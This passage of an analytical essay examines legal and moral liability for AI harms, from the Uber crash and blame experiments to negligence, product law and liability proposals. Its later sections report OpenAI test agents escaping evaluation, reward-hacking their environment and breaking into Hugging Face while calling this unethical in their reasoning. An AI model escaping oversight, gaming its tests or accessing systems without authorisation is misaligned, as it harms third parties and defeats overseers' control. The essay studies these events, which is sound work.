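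The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to deal with *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. By law the NTSB doesn't assign blame, so prosecutors had to decide whom to charge.

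The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before and passed the decision to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019). She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that she gave no reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

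NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. The authorities believed she had been watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program. Her lawyer also argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car, and that without one a crash was only a matter of time.

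Vasquez and Uber were both at fault, but only Vasquez faced criminal prosecution. She knew what her job was, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had some control over the outcome. But the NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber could have foreseen that one of its operators would look away, even if it couldn't have known which one or when. Elish's idea helps explain why Vasquez and Uber were treated differently, but it is less convincing as an excuse for Vasquez.

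Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers couldn't reasonably avoid.

### Whether people blame the machine itself

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two studies on bail decisions, each with about 200 Americans, using real defendants' records from Florida. In one study, an AI program or a human judge advised the court, and in the other, the program or the judge made the decision. Each participant read eight cases, four involving the AI, and rated how much they agreed with statements about it, such as that it should take the blame.

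The statements covered eight meanings of responsibility. Participants gave the AI and the human similar ratings for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation, but rated the human higher on having the task, the authority, the necessary skills and a duty to see the job done properly. Blame and compensation received the least agreement of all, for both the human and the AI, which makes it less surprising that participants blamed the two about equally while thinking the AI had less of a duty. Participants agreed most that whoever advised or decided should justify the advice or decision. They expected this of the AI too, although a program can't owe anyone an explanation in Kiener's sense.

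Experiments on whom people blame for car crashes have produced conflicting results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people each read six stories about a driver's mistake, with either a human or a machine driving. They blamed the machine more, in both simple and complex situations. But *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. Awad and colleagues report that when a person and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake, people blame the machine less. A car company therefore can't assume that automation will attract or deflect blame.

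The most direct evidence comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to a harm, such as losing a business's data. Each participant judged two cases and divided the fault in each among the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

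These participants did not seem to think of AI as a person. The amount of fault they assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much self-control or feeling they attributed to the AI systems they use every day. One participant wrote that the AI was at fault for deleting files, but that it could delete them only because the company's settings allowed it. Participants like this one may mean by "fault" that the AI malfunctioned, as when people say that faulty wiring caused a fire.

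### More autonomy, less blame for the user

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI system decided for itself. British and American participants read about an AI that hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In one of their five studies, about 160 people each read one of three versions and rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

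| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People shifted blame from the user, Brown, to the AI when the AI chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. Besides the AI's autonomy, Brown's conduct could also explain the shift, because Brown was a criminal in the first version and had asked for nothing illegal in the others.

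Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles to see whether people judge humans and machines differently for the same act. Participants were willing to blame an AI, but they held a person to a higher standard. When the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank, they gave him an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

Neither study mentioned who made the AI. A further study with 160 people added the developer. In one version, the developer released the AI to beat its competitors, even though its tests had shown that the AI could attack banks. The user then asked for the hack. In the other, the developer never ran the tests, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, and how much they blamed it didn't differ significantly between the two.

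This suggests that a more autonomous AI doesn't protect its developer from blame, but the two versions differed in more than the AI's autonomy. The developer also behaved differently, and the criminal user in the first version may have drawn some blame away from the developer. Older studies are also inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm done by machines. In another, participants who read about an AI's moral violation judged the AI's conduct more wrong without judging its programmers or their organisation more harshly.

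Some people do excuse the company. In Nguyen and colleagues' data-loss case, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking and didn't blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Nissenbaum warned about this reasoning when she described the computer as a scapegoat. The experiments reveal little about blame for individual engineers, however, because researchers in the newest ones asked about companies.

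### How much blame is left for people

Carro and Lagnado used a separate blame scale for each party, so participants could blame everyone heavily. Participants still blamed the user less when more parties appeared. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged. In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing.

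Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they can no longer blame the AI. Participants divided the fault, learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear any, and then divided it again. Three participants first gave the same percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
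| One participant afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who gave the company 55% moved the AI's whole share to it. The one who gave the company 47% kept everyone else's shares in proportion. The third lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, people moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Excluding people who had roughly kept the proportions, like the one who chose 47%, lowers the figure to 27%. Which figure matters depends on whose fault the AI's behaviour was. If the company is responsible for everything its AI does, as an employer often is for an employee, the higher figure counts the judgments that blamed the company too little. If the user should have checked the AI's work, some of the shift in blame was fair.

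People who blame a machine may therefore blame the company behind it less, even after they learn that the machine can't be liable. This can cost victims money. Under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault receives nothing. Participants who were told about rules of this kind rarely changed the percentages of fault they assigned enough to alter who was owed what.

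### What attitudes can show

These findings don't show that people deserve the blame they get. Brown received an average blame rating of 49 in the version where he gave the AI no instructions, and it is hard to see what he did wrong. The drivers Beckers and colleagues studied are an even clearer reason not to treat blame as proof of fault.

The experiments also don't test Matthias's case, in which everyone took care. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's study was careless or worse in both versions, and Nguyen and colleagues designed their cases so that people shared the fault. The experiments therefore leave open whether people would still insist on a culprit if the laboratory, the firm and the hospital had all done everything right. If they did, that would support Danaher's claim about psychology, but it wouldn't help answer the moral question.

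The results matter more for Da Silva's definition of a gap, which depends partly on robust intuitions. People's intuition about how much to blame a user isn't robust if the blame falls by nearly half when the story describes the AI as two components. Anyone who argues for a gap because they feel that somebody must be responsible should first check that the feeling doesn't depend on how the case is worded.

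People do assign blame with some consistency, though. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally but differed in duty or ability, participants gave the one with more duty and ability at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Participants were much less consistent about how much fault to assign, giving two parties with the same duty and ability shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

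Jurors have to set those amounts, and lawmakers write rules for voters who share the same intuitions. If the chemotherapy patients sued in an American court, jurors might agree that the firm was more at fault than the purchasing manager but disagree widely about how much of the damages each should pay.

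## What present law says, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

The chemotherapy patients need a legal claim that fits what happened before jurors can divide any damages. Few legal rules mention AI agents, so the patients' lawyer would have to rely on older rules about carelessness, defective products and employers. A claim under any of these can succeed, but each has a requirement that an agent's act may not meet. The details vary between countries. California's law matters most at the moment because what appears to be the first lawsuit against a developer over its runaway agents began there in September 2026.

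### Negligence

To prove negligence, the patients would have to show that the firm or the hospital owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable firm or hospital, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, explains that California holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

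In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the software firm's extra week of tests, at £20,000, would prevent a 10% chance of a £1 million harm. P × L is £100,000, so skipping the tests is negligent. But the firm may honestly have put the chance at one in a thousand, because nobody had run this agent in a pharmacy before. On that estimate P × L is only £1,000. The patients would reply that a reasonable firm would have found out the real figure. There is little settled practice for testing agents, so the two sides' experts could disagree about how much testing was enough.

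Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than Matthias's argument suggests. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that Post Office workmen had left unattended, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so he won. Likewise, a missing drug was a kind of harm the software firm could foresee, though perhaps the laboratory could not.

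If the firm, the laboratory and the hospital all took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails and the patients bear the loss. A claim can also fail when somebody was careless, because the patients have to prove the carelessness and the firm holds the test records. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so a business that loses a contract because of its supplier's AI agent may be worse off than a patient with a physical injury.

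### Whether an agent is a defective product

Product liability is strict, so the patients wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they would have to prove that the agent is a product and that it was defective.

Courts developed these rules for physical goods such as cars and bottles, and have often treated software as a service. The hospital's agent runs on someone else's servers, and the hospital pays a subscription. American courts have begun to change their approach. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In California, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide are suing OpenAI in strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, according to MLex's case summary, *OpenAI*. A new EU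 directive expressly counts software as a product.

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* exists when one item differs from its design, like a bottle with a crack. This rarely fits an AI model, since every copy is the same. A *design defect* exists when the whole product line is less safe than it should be, which in many states means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The patients can point to a good one, because the firm could have required approval for cancellations of cancer drugs. Their case would be harder if the fault lay in the model itself, because "train it better" doesn't describe an alternative design, and an expert may be unable to say which change to the training would have stopped the agent from merging those two orders. The third kind is an *inadequate warning*. A laboratory's system card gives it some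 defence to that claim, if a court accepts the card as an adequate warning to a pharmacy.

Strict liability is therefore less strict than it sounds, because a patient who has to show what a better design would have been is close to having to show what a careful designer would have done.

### An agent is not an employee

If a human clerk at the hospital had carelessly cancelled the order, the patients could have sued the hospital without proving that management was at fault, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. But this rule applies only if an employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI purchasing agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. The hospital may therefore have removed the patients' simplest claim by replacing the clerk with software.

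The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to this result. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. He says that if companies were liable for a person's mistakes but could blame faulty AI for the same ones, they would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software even where the software was worse. This argument about incentives is strong, but it doesn't show that courts already apply the rule he recommends.

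The comparison with employees also leaves out the company that made the model. An arrangement with a human agent, such as an estate agent, has only two parties, the agent and the client. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent adds a third, its developer, who decides what it can do and which requests it should refuse. Even if the hospital had to answer for the agent as it does for a clerk, the patients or the hospital would still need another rule to hold the developer responsible.

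Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that the Harvard scholars Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain prefer a comparison with dogs and draw on medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
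| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

The purchasing agent looks like office software but can leave cancer patients without treatment, so it belongs in the same category as pit bulls. The comparison helps because an owner may have to pay for a dog's bite even though the dog has committed no legal wrong.

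### Later choices and contracts

A defendant can also argue that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the harm. The laboratory would point to the firm's instruction about duplicates, the firm to the hospital's decision to run the agent overnight, and the hospital to the purchasing manager. Courts generally accept this defence only when the later act was hard to foresee. If the firm knew that busy hospitals switch off approval steps, it couldn't rely on the manager's decision to do so. The laboratory has a better chance, because the firm and the hospital each made their own choices before its model affected any patients. Rossini (2026) says in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that gaps in liability are greatest for model developers.

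Contracts can move the cost again. The firm's terms might require the hospital to check every order, limit the firm's liability to a year's fees, and oblige the hospital to reimburse it for any claim by a patient. The patients never signed these terms, so they can still sue the firm. But if they win £1 million and the year's fees were £30,000, the hospital may have to pay most of the damages. The firm then has little financial reason to run another week of tests, although it could run them most cheaply. A large hospital group could negotiate, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the terms or do without the agent.

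### Rulings on what AI systems tell people

Courts have been least sympathetic to companies that deny responsibility for what their systems tell the public. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. It wrongly told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, and the airline refused him the discount. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a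 chatbot.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Search engines have long avoided liability for the content of the websites they list because other people wrote it, but Google's system writes the summaries.

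Schneier applies an error rate of about 10% to more than five trillion Google searches a year, and estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The true number must be lower, because not every search produces a summary. But even a much smaller number would be too many for Google to check individually, so a liability rule might force it to improve the system or withdraw it.

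Both rulings help people whom an AI system has misinformed, but neither goes far beyond that. *Moffatt* was a small claim, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The German ruling may be overturned on appeal. In both cases, the company was addressing the public through its own website, so the statement was clearly the company's. A purchasing agent that cancels an order at night isn't making a statement to the patients, and they never relied on the cancellation.

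### Crimes that need intent

Most serious crimes require a guilty act and a guilty mind. Krook considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. There may be nobody to convict, because the agent has no mind in the legal sense, the user never wanted a crime, and the developer couldn't predict it.

Older doctrines for crimes with several participants don't close this gap. Someone who gets an innocent person to commit a crime, for example by asking a friend to carry a suitcase that secretly contains drugs, is as guilty as if they had carried it themselves. But this rule applies only because the person giving the instruction has a guilty mind. If an agent hires a courier through a website and neither the courier nor the agent's user knows what is in the suitcase, neither person has a guilty mind, so the rule doesn't apply.

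The English law on encouraging crime has the same limit. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail was arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had told an AI companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had replied that the plan was "very wise". Krook argues that a person who had said this would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The judge who sentenced Chail did not decide whether the chatbot or the company behind it was at fault.

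A crime is easier to prosecute when a person intended it. If a user tells an agent to rob a bank's customers, as Henry Brown did in one version of Carro and Lagnado's story, the agent's involvement doesn't protect the user from liability. Prosecution is harder when an agent chooses to commit a crime as a way of doing something lawful, as happened in the most serious case so far.

### What OpenAI knew before its agents entered Hugging Face

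In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from the test and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for data that would raise their test scores, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to break into another company.

The legal question is how much the people at OpenAI knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* gives the early dates, taken from OpenAI's report. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the July dates, taken from a complaint against the company. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* covers the announcements.

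| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices that models under test are reaching the open internet | The Next Web |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop | The Next Web |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised system offline and resumes testing two days later | Bot Mutiny |
| 10 and 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Bot Mutiny |
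| Mid-July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion and suspects an AI agent | NPR |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that two of its models were responsible | NPR |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised it was responsible for the break-in when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already shut off the relevant access. OpenAI did not discover the break-in by watching its agents.

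OpenAI's first explanations were short, and Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted them with the detailed account Hugging Face had published. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation under the state's consumer protection laws, and that OpenAI said it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers.

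OpenAI published the review's results on 26 August. It had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The review also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But employees had the information at the time, though they may have misjudged how serious it was. They had seen the agents getting out in May and had discussed an alert in June.

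These facts would give Hugging Face a fairly strong claim in negligence. Once OpenAI knew that its agents could reach the internet, harm to other people's systems was foreseeable, and OpenAI could have paused the tests. It both built and ran the agents, so it can't blame a careless deployer or user. Hugging Face has not sued, and if it did, it would still have to show a loss that negligence law compensates, which may be difficult because the cost of investigating a break-in is mostly financial.

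### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

At a Senate hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make the report read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

The test helps show that the conduct was criminal in kind and which part of the crime is missing. In the edited report, employees decide to break into another company, and American courts have been able to convict companies of their employees' crimes since a Supreme Court case about a railway in 1909. In the real report, only the agents made that decision, so there is no guilty employee whose crime a court could attribute to OpenAI. According to the complaint, the evaluation group METR, which also investigated, found that some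 agents had described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. A prosecutor could use such a statement by a human to prove a guilty mind, but from an AI agent it is at most evidence of what OpenAI could have learned by reading the reasoning.

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that missing element. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the conduct, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute for these hacks. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) also notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

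### Whether repetition ends the excuse

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks this defence is becoming harder for companies to use. In his view, only the first company whose agents did such a thing could say it had no idea they might, and nobody can say that after "a second or third or fourth" incident, as he told Johnson. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents also attacked the software site RubyGems in May and got into Australian government websites.

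The law on dogs once worked in a similar way. Under an old common-law rule, an owner became strictly liable for a bite only after learning that the dog was dangerous, so people said that every dog got one free bite. Farrar presents the OpenAI incident as a version of the wolf scenario, but a closer comparison is with pit bulls that had already got out of the yard twice, because the agents had an owner throughout.

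Kajunju's argument works well for negligence and less well for crimes of intent. Someone who knows that agents sometimes break out, and runs the same test again without better safeguards, is probably negligent and may be reckless, meaning they consciously ignored a serious risk. But the hacking statute requires an intentional break-in, and recklessness about whether one will happen isn't enough. A prosecutor would need something closer to certainty. Many American states count a person as knowingly causing a result if they were practically certain it would follow. With hundreds of agents and many repeated tests, a small chance of escape per test can become a near certainty overall, as happened with the purchasing agent's wrongful cancellations. Few developers would be practically certain of an escape after one or two incidents, but one that kept running the same tests unchanged might be.

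Knowledge in a large company also tends to be spread among different people. One team saw the agents reach the internet in May, and the on-call staff dealt with the alert in June. Perhaps no single person knew enough to expect a break-in. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. This is a legal answer to the problem of many hands, at least for knowledge. Courts have been much less willing to combine different people's states of mind into a single intention.

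### The suit of 29 September 2026

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit based in New York, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. It filed the complaint together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face was taking no action, for what he called structural reasons.

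LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unlawful or unfair. To show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, it relies on the state's hacking statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. It alleges that OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, and gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST says about 700 agents took part in the break-in.

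The complaint tries to meet the knowledge requirement in two ways. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and also that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The allegation about the agents is more novel, because a court would have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as the company's. The allegation about people follows established law but needs better evidence. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Staff who saw an alert and judged it minor were not wilfully blind in this sense. LASST would need to find someone at OpenAI who suspected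 that agents were attacking other companies and chose not to look.

For the "unfair" part, LASST doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke the hacking statute. It argues that OpenAI makes unsafe decisions and leaves other people to bear the harm. This is the earlier complaint about firms that skip tests because hospitals and patients will suffer from the mistakes, and here there is a legal way to take it to court.

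LASST may find it harder to prove its injury than to prove OpenAI's conduct. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, other organisations and the public about the incident, and that it has given three such briefings. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that staff time can count as such a loss if an organisation spent it responding to a threat to its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that such a group would brief people about AI incidents anyway.

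The group wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly entering computer systems without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from other unlawful or unfair practices. It doesn't ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide. Whitmer hopes the injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. An injunction against *knowingly* entering systems has the same weakness as the statute, since OpenAI could say that it didn't know about the next break-in either, although that would be much harder to say after losing such a case.

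An OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in a serious incident, said the company had taken a series of actions in response, and called the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case of its kind. News outlets appear to have reported no ruling by early December 2026, so no court has yet tested these arguments.

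### California's ban on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on a new California statute to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI is broad enough to include the laboratory's model and the firm's agent, and the word "used" means the section also applies to the hospital.

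The Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that nobody had yet won a case with the defence that the bill rules out. Its analysis cites Air Canada's attempt and describes the bill as a way to block the defence before it succeeds. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this objection by allowing defendants to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to show that somebody else was at fault.

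Plaintiffs also still have to prove every part of their claim, which in a negligence case means a duty, a lack of reasonable care, causation and harm. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill doesn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. In LASST's case, section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from treating its agents as independent hackers for whom it has no responsibility. The section doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI can still deny that anyone did, because that disputes part of LASST's claim and doesn't rely on the forbidden defence.

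The line between the forbidden argument and the permitted ones will be difficult to draw. Suppose the chemotherapy patients sued the software firm in California. The firm could not argue that it is not liable because the agent cancelled the order by itself. It could argue that it had tested thousands of similar orders, that the agent had never merged two of them, and that no reasonable company would have expected it to start. Both arguments rely on the agent having done something its makers had not chosen, but the permitted one requires the firm to produce its tests and defend them, so a firm that ran none would lose. A firm that had taken every reasonable precaution would win on negligence, and the patients would then need a jury to find that the agent was a defective product.

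## Proposals to make developers pay

Under present law, the chemotherapy patients may have to bear the losses from a failure that only other people could have prevented. Several lawmakers and legal scholars want the companies that build AI agents to pay more often, in some cases even when they took every reasonable precaution. The proposals differ on who pays, which harms are covered, and what a victim has to prove.

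### Negligence and strict liability compared

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should usually put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The patients could do nothing about the cancelled order. The hospital could have paid a pharmacist to read every cancellation, but the software firm could have fixed the problem once for all its customers.

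Suppose the firm can run up to two extra weeks of tests at £20,000 a week, with these average results:

| Extra weeks of tests | Cost of tests | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| 1 | £20,000 | £50,000 | £70,000 |
| 2 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £80,000 |

One week of testing is best, because a second week costs £20,000 and prevents only £10,000 of harm. Under negligence, a firm that tests for one week has taken reasonable care, so it pays only the £20,000 for testing and the patients bear the remaining £50,000. Under strict liability, the firm bears the total in the last column, which is still lowest at one week. Both rules therefore lead to the same amount of testing, but under strict liability the firm compensates the patients for the £50,000 of harm.

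The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the two rules also affect whether a firm sells a risky product at all. If this agent earns the firm £60,000 before the costs of testing and harm, the firm makes £40,000 under negligence and loses £10,000 under strict liability. If £60,000 is all the agent is worth to anyone, the firm should not sell it, and only strict liability gives the firm a reason not to. If hospitals gain more from the agent than they pay for it, the firm can raise the price.

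Strict liability has a further advantage for AI because a court judging negligence, like one looking for a design defect, will struggle to tell whether different training would have made a model safer. A firm that must pay for harm even when it wasn't negligent has a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought to demand. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, adds that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

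### Harms larger than the company

All this assumes the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an expected cost of $500 million. If its developer is worth $10 billion, the disaster would bankrupt the developer, but the most it can lose is that $10 billion. Its expected loss is therefore 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A $200 million precaution that removes the risk would be well worth taking for society, but the developer would spend twice what it saved.

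Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when its assets are too small to pay the damages it owes. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces what victims have to prove but doesn't give the company more money to pay them. The worst disasters that people fear from AI might leave no courts to award damages.

The same problem arises when a criminal with little money uses a model to do great harm. The Institute for Law & AI argues that victims will go without compensation if they can sue only "small, hostile actors with limited funds". It recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers when the harm comes from an attack on critical infrastructure or from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

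### Weil's answer

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a way to restore the missing incentive. He would first treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, which means they would have to pay for the harm they caused even if they had taken reasonable care.

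Weil would also let courts award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, in cases that came close to being much worse. In the example, nobody who can prevent the harm bears $400 million of its expected cost. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, in which an agent escapes and does $5 million of damage before staff stop it. If the developer must pay $2 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, its expected cost rises by 20% of that amount, which covers the missing $400 million. The developer can afford the $2 billion, and now has a reason to pay for the $200 million precaution. Weil would make the damages highest where precautions against the small harm would also work against the large one.

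The break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a near miss, because agents that can escape a test and enter another company's systems could have done far more damage.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy systems with dangerous capabilities. A fair premium for full cover of the risk in the example would be about $500 million, which the developer would have to pay before any harm occurred. An insurer that could see that the precaution worked would lower the premium by more than the cost of the precaution.

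### Objections to Weil

The punitive award in the example is 400 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional, though courts may consider harm that could have happened. American law also usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would impose them on developers who were neither malicious nor reckless. He acknowledges that this would be a large change, and legislatures may have to make it.

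The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% rather than 1%, the right award falls from $2 billion to $200 million. Two juries could easily differ by that much even if the experts they heard were honest. Weil can fairly reply that a regulator deciding whether to allow the model would need the same estimate. But a regulator can set one figure for everyone and revise it, while a jury decides a single case after an alarming event.

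Large penalties for near misses would give companies a reason to hide them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but the developer may be the only one who knows about an escape that does no visible damage. Weil's plan therefore needs a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment higher than the damages a company could avoid by keeping quiet.

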